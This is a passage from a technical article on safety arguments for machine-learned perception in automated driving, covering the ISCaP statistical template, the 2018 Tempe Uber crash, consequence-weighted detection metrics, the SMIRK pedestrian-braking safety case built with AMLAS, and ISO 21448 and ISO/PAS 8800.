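For example, if 10 of 10,000 representative frames contain a hazardous error, m is 0.001. At the paper's 99% confidence level, z is 2.58. The margin is then 2.58 × √(0.001 × 0.999 / 10,000), or about 0.0008, so the upper limit is about 0.0018.

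The formula for m in the 2021 paper appears to contain a misprint. It uses the symbol for "not in", so it counts the frames without the hazardous error. A detector that misses 5.2% of cars would then have m = 0.948, but the case study uses 0.052. Engineers reusing the formula should check it against the journal version, *The Missing Link* (2022).

The margin also relies on a bell-curve approximation, which the researchers consider good enough for more than 30 frames, but it is inaccurate when errors are rare. If a test of 10,000 frames finds no errors, the formula gives an upper limit of zero, whereas an exact binomial calculation gives about 0.0005. The 4.5% for crowded scenes presumably comes from 3 misses in 67 frames. For those counts, an exact calculation raises the upper limit from 11% to about 15%, and the crowded misperception rate from 0.002 to about 0.036. The overall limit becomes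 roughly 16 times weaker, or one crash in about 320 kilometres.

### Why found failures cannot enter the estimate

Suppose engineers have the 10 errors in 10,000 representative frames and also run a gradient search that finds 500 failure images. If they add these images to the test set, the error rate becomes 510 in 10,500, or 4.9%. If they run the search for twice as long and find 1,000, it becomes 9.2%. Neither figure estimates the detector's error rate on the road, because the number of failure images depends on how long the search ran.

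A search selects images that the detector gets wrong, and engineers can correct for this bias only if they know how large it is. If low sun occurs in 1% of real encounters but in 50% of the test frames, they can multiply the weight of each low-sun frame by 1/50. They can't do this for an image produced by a gradient search, because nobody knows how likely it is to occur on the road. The probability might be one in a million or zero.

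Failures found by search can reveal a viewing condition missing from the argument's list. Suppose a search finds many failures on images of stopped cars in low sun. Engineers then add low sun as a condition, use weather and traffic data to estimate how often it occurs, and record a new, representative set of low-sun frames. They don't use the failure images in the calculation.

Adding one condition can change the result dramatically. In this invented example, low sun occurs in 1% of encounters. The detector misses a stopped car in 30% of low-sun frames and 5% of others, and a crash again takes 14 misses in 55 frames:

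| | Miss rate per frame | Probability of 14 or more misses |
|---|---|---|
| Low sun not listed, all frames pooled | 5.25% | 0.0000007 |
| Low sun listed, within low sun | 30% | 0.81 |
| Low sun listed, average over all encounters | 5.25% | 0.008 |

The detector and its average miss rate are the same in both calculations, but the second predicts about 12,000 times as many dangerous sequences. The pooled calculation applies the average miss rate to every encounter, although the misses are concentrated in the 1% with low sun. A search that finds such a condition can therefore correct an estimate that was wrong by a factor of thousands, even though the search itself produces no numerical estimate.

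If the search finds a new type of error instead, such as placing cars several metres too far away, engineers have to extend the error pattern. If it finds a new way for the car to crash, they have to add a hazard.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its report as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The crash is a good test for ISCaP because the car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before it hit her and tracked her until the impact, but never labelled her as a pedestrian.

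The system predicted where an object would go from its previous positions and from a typical goal for its label. It assumed, for example, that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, so the system assumed that they would stay where they were. Whenever an object's label changed, the system discarded its previous positions. The recorded data show how this affected the predictions:

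| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays where it is |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays where it is |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Follows the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays where it is |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Follows the lane next to the car's |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays where it is, partly in the car's lane |
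| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system recognised an emergency only in the last row. It then waited one second, as designed, to avoid braking hard for false alarms. It also did not brake fully if braking could no longer prevent the collision. The car was travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) just before it hit the woman.

In ISCaP's terms, the scenario is a pedestrian crossing a fast road away from a crosswalk. The error pattern is harder to define. The stopped-car study considers only missed objects and assumes that once the system detects an object, it perceives everything else correctly. Under that pattern, the Tempe crash would have involved no hazardous error. Classification FMEA would come closer, because "pedestrian labelled as other" is a failure mode with the effect "predicted to stay where she is". But changing the label was itself dangerous because it erased the woman's previous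 positions, so the analysts would need another entry for it.

Steady labels might not have been enough either. Starting 2.5 seconds before the impact, the system labelled the woman as a bicycle for about a second without interruption, and still predicted that she would travel along the next lane. With a steady "pedestrian" label, the system could have predicted from her movement that she was about to cross.

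How long the errors had to last to cause the collision depends on how quickly the car could stop. The system could brake at up to 7 m/s² and took 1.4 seconds to reach that rate, so it needed about 42 metres to stop from 72 km/h. The car was almost 50 metres away 2.6 seconds before the impact, but only about 22 metres away at 1.2 seconds. If the system had made a correct prediction at 2.6 seconds and braked at once, it would have prevented the collision. Any sequence of errors is therefore hazardous if it keeps the system from predicting the crossing until the car is within about 42 metres, however many labels the sequence contains.

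The binomial formula would not apply to this pattern because it assumes that errors are independent. The system probably failed to recognize a person walking beside a bicycle at night for the same reason in frame after frame.

The engineers might not have listed the Tempe scenario at all, since the system's design did not take jaywalking pedestrians into account, according to the NTSB. In ISCaP, an overlooked hazard belongs in the first term of the sum, which covers crashes outside all listed patterns. Salay and colleagues suggest basing that term on a US catalogue of situations that precede crashes, which covers 99.4% of reported crashes of light vehicles. This could have helped in Tempe, because pedestrians in the road are a familiar cause of crashes. But the catalogue is based on crashes by human drivers, so it may miss failures specific to automated systems, such as discarding a pedestrian's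 earlier positions when her classification changes.

The crash also shows how much the other factors matter. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. While the car was moving, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. A crash-rate estimate that assumed an attentive operator would have been much too low.

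Uber had also switched off the car's own emergency braking during automated driving. The manufacturer, Volvo, later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with this system on and ideal sensors. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. This suggests that the same labelling errors would have been far less dangerous with a working backup, although 17 in 20 is not a probability, because Volvo chose the variations. After the crash, Uber made that backup available, changed its software to keep an object's previous positions when its label changes, and allowed full braking to reduce the severity of an unavoidable crash.

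### Metrics that weigh errors by consequence

ISCaP requires a separate analysis of each hazard, which takes a lot of work. Several recent metrics instead assign a consequence to each error automatically, so that developers can compare detectors without a complete safety case.

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, convert errors into braking. For a missed object, they calculate the hardest braking that the car would have needed at any point during the miss. If the object is stationary, the formula is

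a = v² / (2(R − v · t))

where v is the car's speed, R is the distance and t is a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. At 50 km/h, a stopped car 30 metres away requires 3.7 m/s², and one 20 metres away requires 6.1 m/s². For an invented object, they multiply the average braking it would call for by the time it persists. One false detection that lasted 19 seconds would have cost a car 7.2 m/s of speed, although it never required more than mild braking.

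In two large collections of recorded drives, 65 to 93% of the errors fell below the researchers' thresholds for a critical error. The method doesn't use a map of the lanes, so it can rate an error as critical when it isn't dangerous. In one collection, about 90% of the missed cars it rated critical were not in the recording car's path. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to find errors worth examining, not to certify safety.

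*EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the probability that a missed object will be in a collision by the severity of that collision, and gives extra weight to the worst error in each frame. In one simulated scene, a car approaches a junction and its detector misses a vehicle coming from the left. As the two vehicles get closer, the safety score for object detection falls from 0.74 to 0.04. The F1 score, a standard measure that accounts for both missed objects and false detections, stays between 0.76 and 0.93 because the detector finds most of the other vehicles. The simulation used a statistical model of a sensor instead of a real detector, so it shows how the score works but not how often real detectors make such errors.

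A better test of a metric is whether it predicts collisions. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports how closely several metrics matched the collision rate in closed-loop simulation. Mean average precision, the usual benchmark, had a correlation of 0.699, where 1 is a perfect match. A combined metric that also penalises a detector for placing an object further away than it is, or for failing to cover the side facing the car, reached 0.925. The researchers then trained a driving network with a loss function based on a similar idea. The share of planned paths that led to a collision fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, even though the network's standard detection score got slightly worse.

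These metrics share a weakness, because an error's consequences depend on the software that uses the detector's output. Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, ran the same detector at low and high resolution and passed both sets of detections to two published planners, programs that choose the car's path and speed. They scored each planner's decision by whether it led to a collision or left too little clearance. In 1,440 recorded situations, switching to the high-resolution detections changed this score 45 times for one planner and 5 times for the other.

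Better detection did not reliably lead to better decisions either. In a test with a simple braking controller on 850 recorded scenes, the higher resolution made the decision worse in 47% of the frames where it made any difference. In one frame, it revealed a bus that the low-resolution version had missed, but the system misjudged the bus's position and braked hard even though the bus was outside the car's path. Cong and Luong scored single decisions, which poorly predicted what happened later. When they let one planner drive on for 8 seconds in 70 cases where the outcome changed, the single decision had predicted the direction of the change in only 57% of them.

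In ISCaP, a misperception rate therefore applies only to a particular combination of detector, tracker and planner. Salay and colleagues designed the template so that engineers who retrain the detector only have to repeat the frame tests and recalculate the limits. Changing the other software is more disruptive. If the tracker in their case study dropped an object after 4 misses instead of 9, then 9 misses instead of 14 would be enough for a crash. In normal scenes, the limit on the misperception rate would rise from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 96, even though the detector would make the same errors.

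## A complete safety case for a pedestrian braking system (SMIRK)

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for both a perception component and the system that uses it. ISCaP leaves the perception component to a separate argument. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in ESI Pro-SiVIC, an industry-grade driving simulator. The code, images and safety case are all public, so anyone can compare the claims with the test results. SMIRK appears to miss one of its own requirements, and it passes another only because the result is averaged over different pedestrians.

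### How SMIRK decides to brake

SMIRK brakes only if the radar, the camera and a check for unfamiliar inputs all support it:

1. The radar detects an object, and the software calculates the time to a collision if neither the car nor the object changes speed or direction. If this is less than 4 seconds, SMIRK takes the latest camera image.
2. YOLOv5s, a small version of the object detector YOLO, searches the image for a pedestrian and gives each box it draws a confidence score.
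3. An autoencoder rebuilds the part of the image inside the box. SMIRK rejects the detection if the reconstruction error is too large, which suggests an unfamiliar input.
4. A few rules reject impossible detections, such as a flying pedestrian.
5. If the detection passes, SMIRK brakes with maximum force.

Borg and colleagues call steps 3 and 4 the safety cage. Once the cage rejects an object, it keeps rejecting that object, whatever later images show. SMIRK switches off the autoencoder for objects closer than 10 metres because the autoencoder was unreliable at that range.

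The researchers deliberately kept the operational design domain small. SMIRK is for single-lane country roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed.

### The six stages of AMLAS

The team built the safety case with AMLAS, a method from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages with 34 artefacts, from requirements to test results. The method covers only the machine-learned component, so engineers have to supply the safety requirements for the whole system, including how much risk is acceptable.

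| Stage | Purpose | What the SMIRK team produced |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Identify what the system's safety requires of the component | Descriptions of the system and its domain, one system requirement, two hazards |
| 2. Requirements | Turn this into measurable targets | Two safety requirements, refined into six for performance and four for robustness |
| 3. Data | Show that the data suit the requirements | 20 data requirements, three separate data sets, data tests |
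| 4. Learning | Train the model and justify the choices | The detector, a development log, internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Test the model independently | Results from engineers who had no part in its development |
| 6. Deployment | Test the component inside the system | 38 driving scenarios, their results, a log of erroneous behaviour |

Twelve of the 34 artefacts make up the safety argument. For each stage, AMLAS provides a pattern, which is a diagram that links claims to the evidence they need. The team adapted each pattern and wrote a completed version. Most completed versions are a single sentence listing the supporting documents, so a reviewer has to open those documents to judge the evidence.

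In stage 1, the team identified two hazards. SMIRK can miss a pedestrian, or it can brake when no pedestrian is in the way, which they call ghost braking. They rated a missed pedestrian as more severe but easier to control, because the driver can still brake. The controllability rating is optimistic, since a driver who needs emergency braking has often not seen the pedestrian.

The performance requirements from stage 2 apply when a collision is less than 4 seconds away:

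- Detect pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93%.
- Miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
- Produce no more than one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 metres.
- In 99% of sequences of five images, miss no pedestrian within 80 metres in more than one image.
- Locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres.
- Process at least 10 images per second.

The 93% comes from the AMLAS guidance, where Hawkins and colleagues give it only as an example of a requirement. Borg and colleagues write that they validated the figure in a feasibility study and in system tests. Such tests can show that SMIRK reaches 93%, but not that 93% is safe enough. Showing that would require a limit on collisions and a calculation like ISCaP's to connect the limit to the detector, and SMIRK's safety case has neither.

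For stage 3, the team simulated 4,928 scenes with pedestrians and 100 with simple shapes. The simulator had eight suitable human figures, and the team used each in only one data set. They trained the detector on two men and a woman, and ran the final verification on a different woman, a child and a male road worker. This is a stricter test than using new images of the same figures, but the result for each type of pedestrian comes from a single figure.

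### One requirement from hazard to test result

The limit on false detections shows how the stages connect. It comes from the ghost braking hazard in stage 1. In stage 2, the team required the component to reject inputs unlike its training data and allowed at most one false detection per 1,000 images.

At 10 images per second, the detector processes 40 images of an object that stays on a collision course for 4 seconds. If one mistake is enough to trigger braking and the mistakes are independent, an error rate of 0.1% per image leads to ghost braking for about 1 object in 25. The researchers do not explain why this would be acceptable.

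In stage 4, they chose the confidence score above which SMIRK accepts a detection. A higher threshold prevents more false detections but misses more pedestrians. They set it at 0.448, which kept false detections to 0.1% on 27,843 images held back from the training. Those images came from the development data, in which the only shape was a cylinder. The later tests used new shapes:

| | Internal test | Verification |
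|---|---|---|
| Shapes shown | Spheres and cones | Cubes and pyramids |
| False detections per image, detector alone | 0.42% | 0.21% |
| False detections per image, with safety cage | 0.012% | 0.015% |

The detector alone therefore failed the requirement in both tests, and the whole component met it only with the cage. The remaining false detections were inaccurate boxes around real pedestrians.

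Even the 0.42% greatly understates how badly the detector handled the new shapes, because about 97% of the test images contained a pedestrian. The published tables imply that only 708 images in each test showed a shape within 80 metres. On these, the detector alone made 428 false detections in the internal test and 306 in the verification, or about 60 and 43 per 100 images. If half of the test images had shown shapes, its false detection rate in the internal test would have been several hundred times the limit. The cage rejected every shape, so the argument for preventing ghost braking depends almost entirely on the cage.

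### Who the safety cage rejects

The cage also rejects some real pedestrians. These are the shares of pedestrians missed in the verification images, at all distances unless the table gives a range:

| Group | Detector alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|
| All pedestrians | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| Closer than 50 m | 0.2% | 3.4% |
| 50 to 80 m | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Running | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Walking | 2.4% | 3.5% |
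| Partly outside the image | 16.0% | 21.9% |
| Man (the road worker) | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| Woman | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Child | 6.1% | 6.4% |

Within 50 metres, the cage raised the number of misses from 165 to 2,927. Borg and colleagues report an overall miss rate of 3.2%, which is within the 7% limit. But 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses were images of the road worker. By the study's method of counting, SMIRK missed over 8% of the road worker images at that range, which exceeds the limit.

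A likely reason is that the road worker's clothes look unlike anything in the training data, which showed only casual and business clothes. The cage rejected an unfamiliar input, as its designers intended. Borg and colleagues do not comment on the road worker, but they analyse the child separately as the most troublesome case and find that the requirements still hold, since most of the child's misses were beyond 80 metres.

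SMIRK more clearly fails the requirement for sequences of five images, which as written allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences. With the cage, the rate was 2.3%. The results tables give the limit as 3% without explaining the change, and Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets the requirement. The detector alone had a rate of 0.13%, so the cage again caused the problem. No other requirement limits repeated misses, which are the most dangerous kind.

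SMIRK easily met the requirement for locating pedestrians. The largest error in the verification was 12.8 centimetres.

### Tests of the whole braking system

Results for single images can be a poor guide to what a car does, as the earlier comparison of offline and online testing showed. So the SMIRK team also ran the complete system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and 13 with a shape. They repeated the scenarios with random changes of up to 10% in every numerical value.

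SMIRK never braked for a shape. In all 25 pedestrian scenarios, it started braking as soon as the time to a collision fell below 4 seconds, and it prevented 23 collisions. In one of the other two, the pedestrian was only 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 11 m/s, and braking reduced the impact speed to 3.1 m/s. In the other, a pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, which hit her at 15.99 m/s. They would have met after about a second, and braking hard for that long should have slowed the car by several metres per second. Borg and colleagues mention that the car barely slowed but don't explain why.

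Four of the scenarios included the road worker, and SMIRK braked for him immediately each time. This is reassuring, but if the cage rejects him only on some approaches, four scenarios could easily be too few to reveal it.

The early braking also makes the tests fairly easy to pass. In one scenario, the car was travelling at 19 m/s and came no closer than 28 metres to the pedestrian. It would probably have avoided her even if the detector had missed her for another second.

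The researchers chose the 25 scenarios from 2,430 combinations. The scenarios can't cover every pair of values, although the researchers write that they do, because the six types of pedestrian and five walking directions alone make 30 pairs. The main gap is in walking direction. Only one scenario has a pedestrian heading straight for the car, and it is the one that ended at almost full speed. The image tests don't fill this gap, because the researchers didn't report those results separately for each direction.

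### Lessons for developers

Borg and colleagues warn that simulators are particularly poor sources of negative examples, meaning images in which the detector should find nothing. A simulator shows only what someone has added, whereas a camera on a real road also records bins, signposts, animals and shadows that nobody planned to include. The researchers found that the detector needed images of cylinders to learn to distinguish pedestrians from simple shapes, but it generalised little from cylinders to cones and spheres. How to specify negative examples for simulated data remains an open question.

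Evaluating a detector also took the team more effort than expected. They compared the predicted box with the true one using intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A detection counted as correct if its IoU was at least 0.5. In one image, the true box was much larger than the predicted one, probably because of a single pixel of the pedestrian below the visible arm. The IoU was 0.3, so the detection counted as a false positive, although braking would have been correct.

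The published detection rate illustrates the problem. The team divided correct detections by all images within 80 metres, including those without a pedestrian. This gave 94.4%, just above the required 93%, but even a perfect detector would have scored 96.3%. Among the images with a pedestrian, the detection rate was 98.0%.

The SMIRK team also changed the fitness function, the score used to choose which version of a network to keep after training. YOLOv5's default score depends mostly on how tightly the boxes fit. The team replaced it with average precision at an IoU of 0.5, which combines missed and false detections and does not reward a tighter fit beyond that threshold. They considered also rewarding fairness or accuracy for particular groups, but preferred a score that a safety reviewer could understand. However, a single average can hide a serious change. Within 50 metres, the cage reduced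 average precision only from 0.995 to 0.976, while the number of misses rose almost 18-fold.

### Where searched-for failures could have entered

Borg and colleagues tested SMIRK on a fixed grid of conditions, which they consider a necessary starting point, and left directed searches for failures to future work. The safety case's log of erroneous behaviour therefore lists only weaknesses that ordinary testing revealed: partly hidden pedestrians, distant children and the autoencoder's poor performance at close range.

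AMLAS would have allowed more evidence, since Hawkins and colleagues list DeepXplore and proofs of local robustness as options for stage 5. They doubt the usefulness of proofs for single images, because knowing that a label stays the same under pixel changes of up to 0.06 reveals little about how the network performs in rain. They describe DeepXplore's neuron coverage more favourably, as similar to coverage in ordinary software, although experiments had already cast doubt on the value of neuron coverage.

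A search could contribute at three points in the argument:

- In stage 3, one of SMIRK's data requirements calls for examples that reflect known failure modes. A search could find such modes before the team collects the data.
- In stage 5, Hawkins and colleagues recommend collecting more verification data around points where a model fails. Their example is a network that predicts stopping distances and is unsafe at three isolated points.
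- In stage 6, the log has to include erroneous inputs, including those from adversarial behaviour, so that engineers can design a response.

The road worker would have been a good starting point. A program could vary his distance, walking direction and clothing to find when the cage starts rejecting him. Because the cage never reverses a rejection, one rejected image early in the approach would prevent braking. This might produce a rule such as "high-visibility jacket, closer than 30 metres", which engineers could add to the log and test on new figures.

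AMLAS also requires developers to stay unaware of the verification data. If the verification team finds failure images and gives them to the developers for retraining, it needs new images to show that the retrained detector is safe.

### What the standards require in late 2026

The two main standards set out what a manufacturer has to show but leave open how to test it. ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, comes closest to requiring a search for failures. According to *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026), it requires manufacturers to identify triggering conditions (clause 7), evaluate the remaining risk (clause 8), plan their tests (clause 9), verify the system in known scenarios (clause 10) and look for unknown dangerous ones (clause 11).

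A failure image can help with clauses 7 and 11, but manufacturers need acceptance criteria to show that the remaining risk is low enough. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) lists several accepted principles, such as that the system should be at least as safe as a competent human driver. Engineers translate the principle into a measurable target, such as at most one undesired event per million kilometres, and then into targets for each type of scenario. They can use simulation, test tracks and road tests as evidence, provided the results are statistically strong enough. SMIRK's tests have no such target.

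The ISO standard excludes deliberate attacks, both cybersecurity threats and "feature abuse", meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use. A misclassified stop sign is therefore a SOTIF problem if dirt caused the error, but not if someone put a sticker on the sign to fool the classifier. A failure image from a gradient search can still be relevant if engineers find a cause that doesn't require an attacker. Borg and colleagues gave security a low priority in SMIRK because of this exclusion, though they see good reasons to analyse safety and security together.

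The newer document, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, applies to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production vehicles. It describes properties of AI systems that can support a safety argument but, according to ISO, does not go into the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. Hodge and colleagues find that it defines objectives without prescribing how to meet them. They also read it as requiring synthetic edge cases, rare situations at the limits of the operational design domain, to expose gaps in the data and the model. ISO's published scope does not mention edge cases, so a manufacturer who relies on that summary alone could overlook this.

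Companies therefore set their own numbers, which need careful checking. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm derive example requirements for a network that decides whether a car is on a road where hands-off driving is allowed. The network must be right at least 99% of the time and give no more than one wrong output in ten hours. At five outputs per second, it produces 180,000 outputs in ten hours, so 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors, which is 1,800 times as many as the second limit allows.

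The same example shows why an ASIL is a poor guide to which components need this analysis. The researchers rated unintended activation of hands-off driving as QM under ISO 26262, which means it requires no special safety measures. They still had to assess the remaining risk under ISO 21448, because people could be hurt and the driver might not be able to prevent it.

ISO has marked both documents for revision, ISO 21448 in October 2025 and ISO/PAS 8800 in February 2026. The British standards body lists ISO 21448 as current but under review.

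### Complete in form, weak in evidence

Critics of safety cases argue that a team can complete every part of one without showing that the system is safe. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) warn in *Defeater Cards* that teams often document defeaters poorly, which makes it possible to game an audit and create false confidence. Defeaters are conditions or gaps that undermine a claim. For example, the claim that a drone can fly safely in the current wind fails if there is unexpected turbulence higher up.

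Hodge and colleagues criticise the evidence because precision and recall on a fixed data set can hide local failures and don't show how a network will handle unfamiliar situations. For example, an acceptable average hides the network's failures to detect the road worker.

Borg and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. Willers and colleagues had raised doubts about accuracy figures and about when evidence is sufficient. Borg and colleagues reply that they also tested the complete braking system, and they maintain that their evidence is sufficient for SMIRK's small domain. The system tests resolve the doubt about accuracy figures but not the one about sufficiency, because the team never defined an acceptable collision risk.

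Their better defence is that they published everything and invited others to scrutinise the case. The problems with the road worker, the 3% limit and the 30 pairs are visible only because they did so. It would be unfair to conclude that SMIRK's safety case is worse than those that manufacturers keep private.

Gohar and colleagues also want to keep safety cases. They propose a standard card for each defeater, based on a review of 46 papers. A card for SMIRK could record the road worker as a counterexample to the claim that the system misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. It would also record who found the problem and how, where it applies, how severe and likely it is, what the team did about it and what risk remains. A team could add a failure image found by a search to a safety case in the same way. The researchers have tried the cards on two systems but have not yet tested whether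 the cards help reviewers find more problems.

Recording who contributed may be difficult in practice. Gohar and colleagues want each card to document the contributors' expertise so that reviewers can judge its credibility. In the SMIRK project, the industrial partners were so worried about liability that the team largely removed the record of which partner contributed what.
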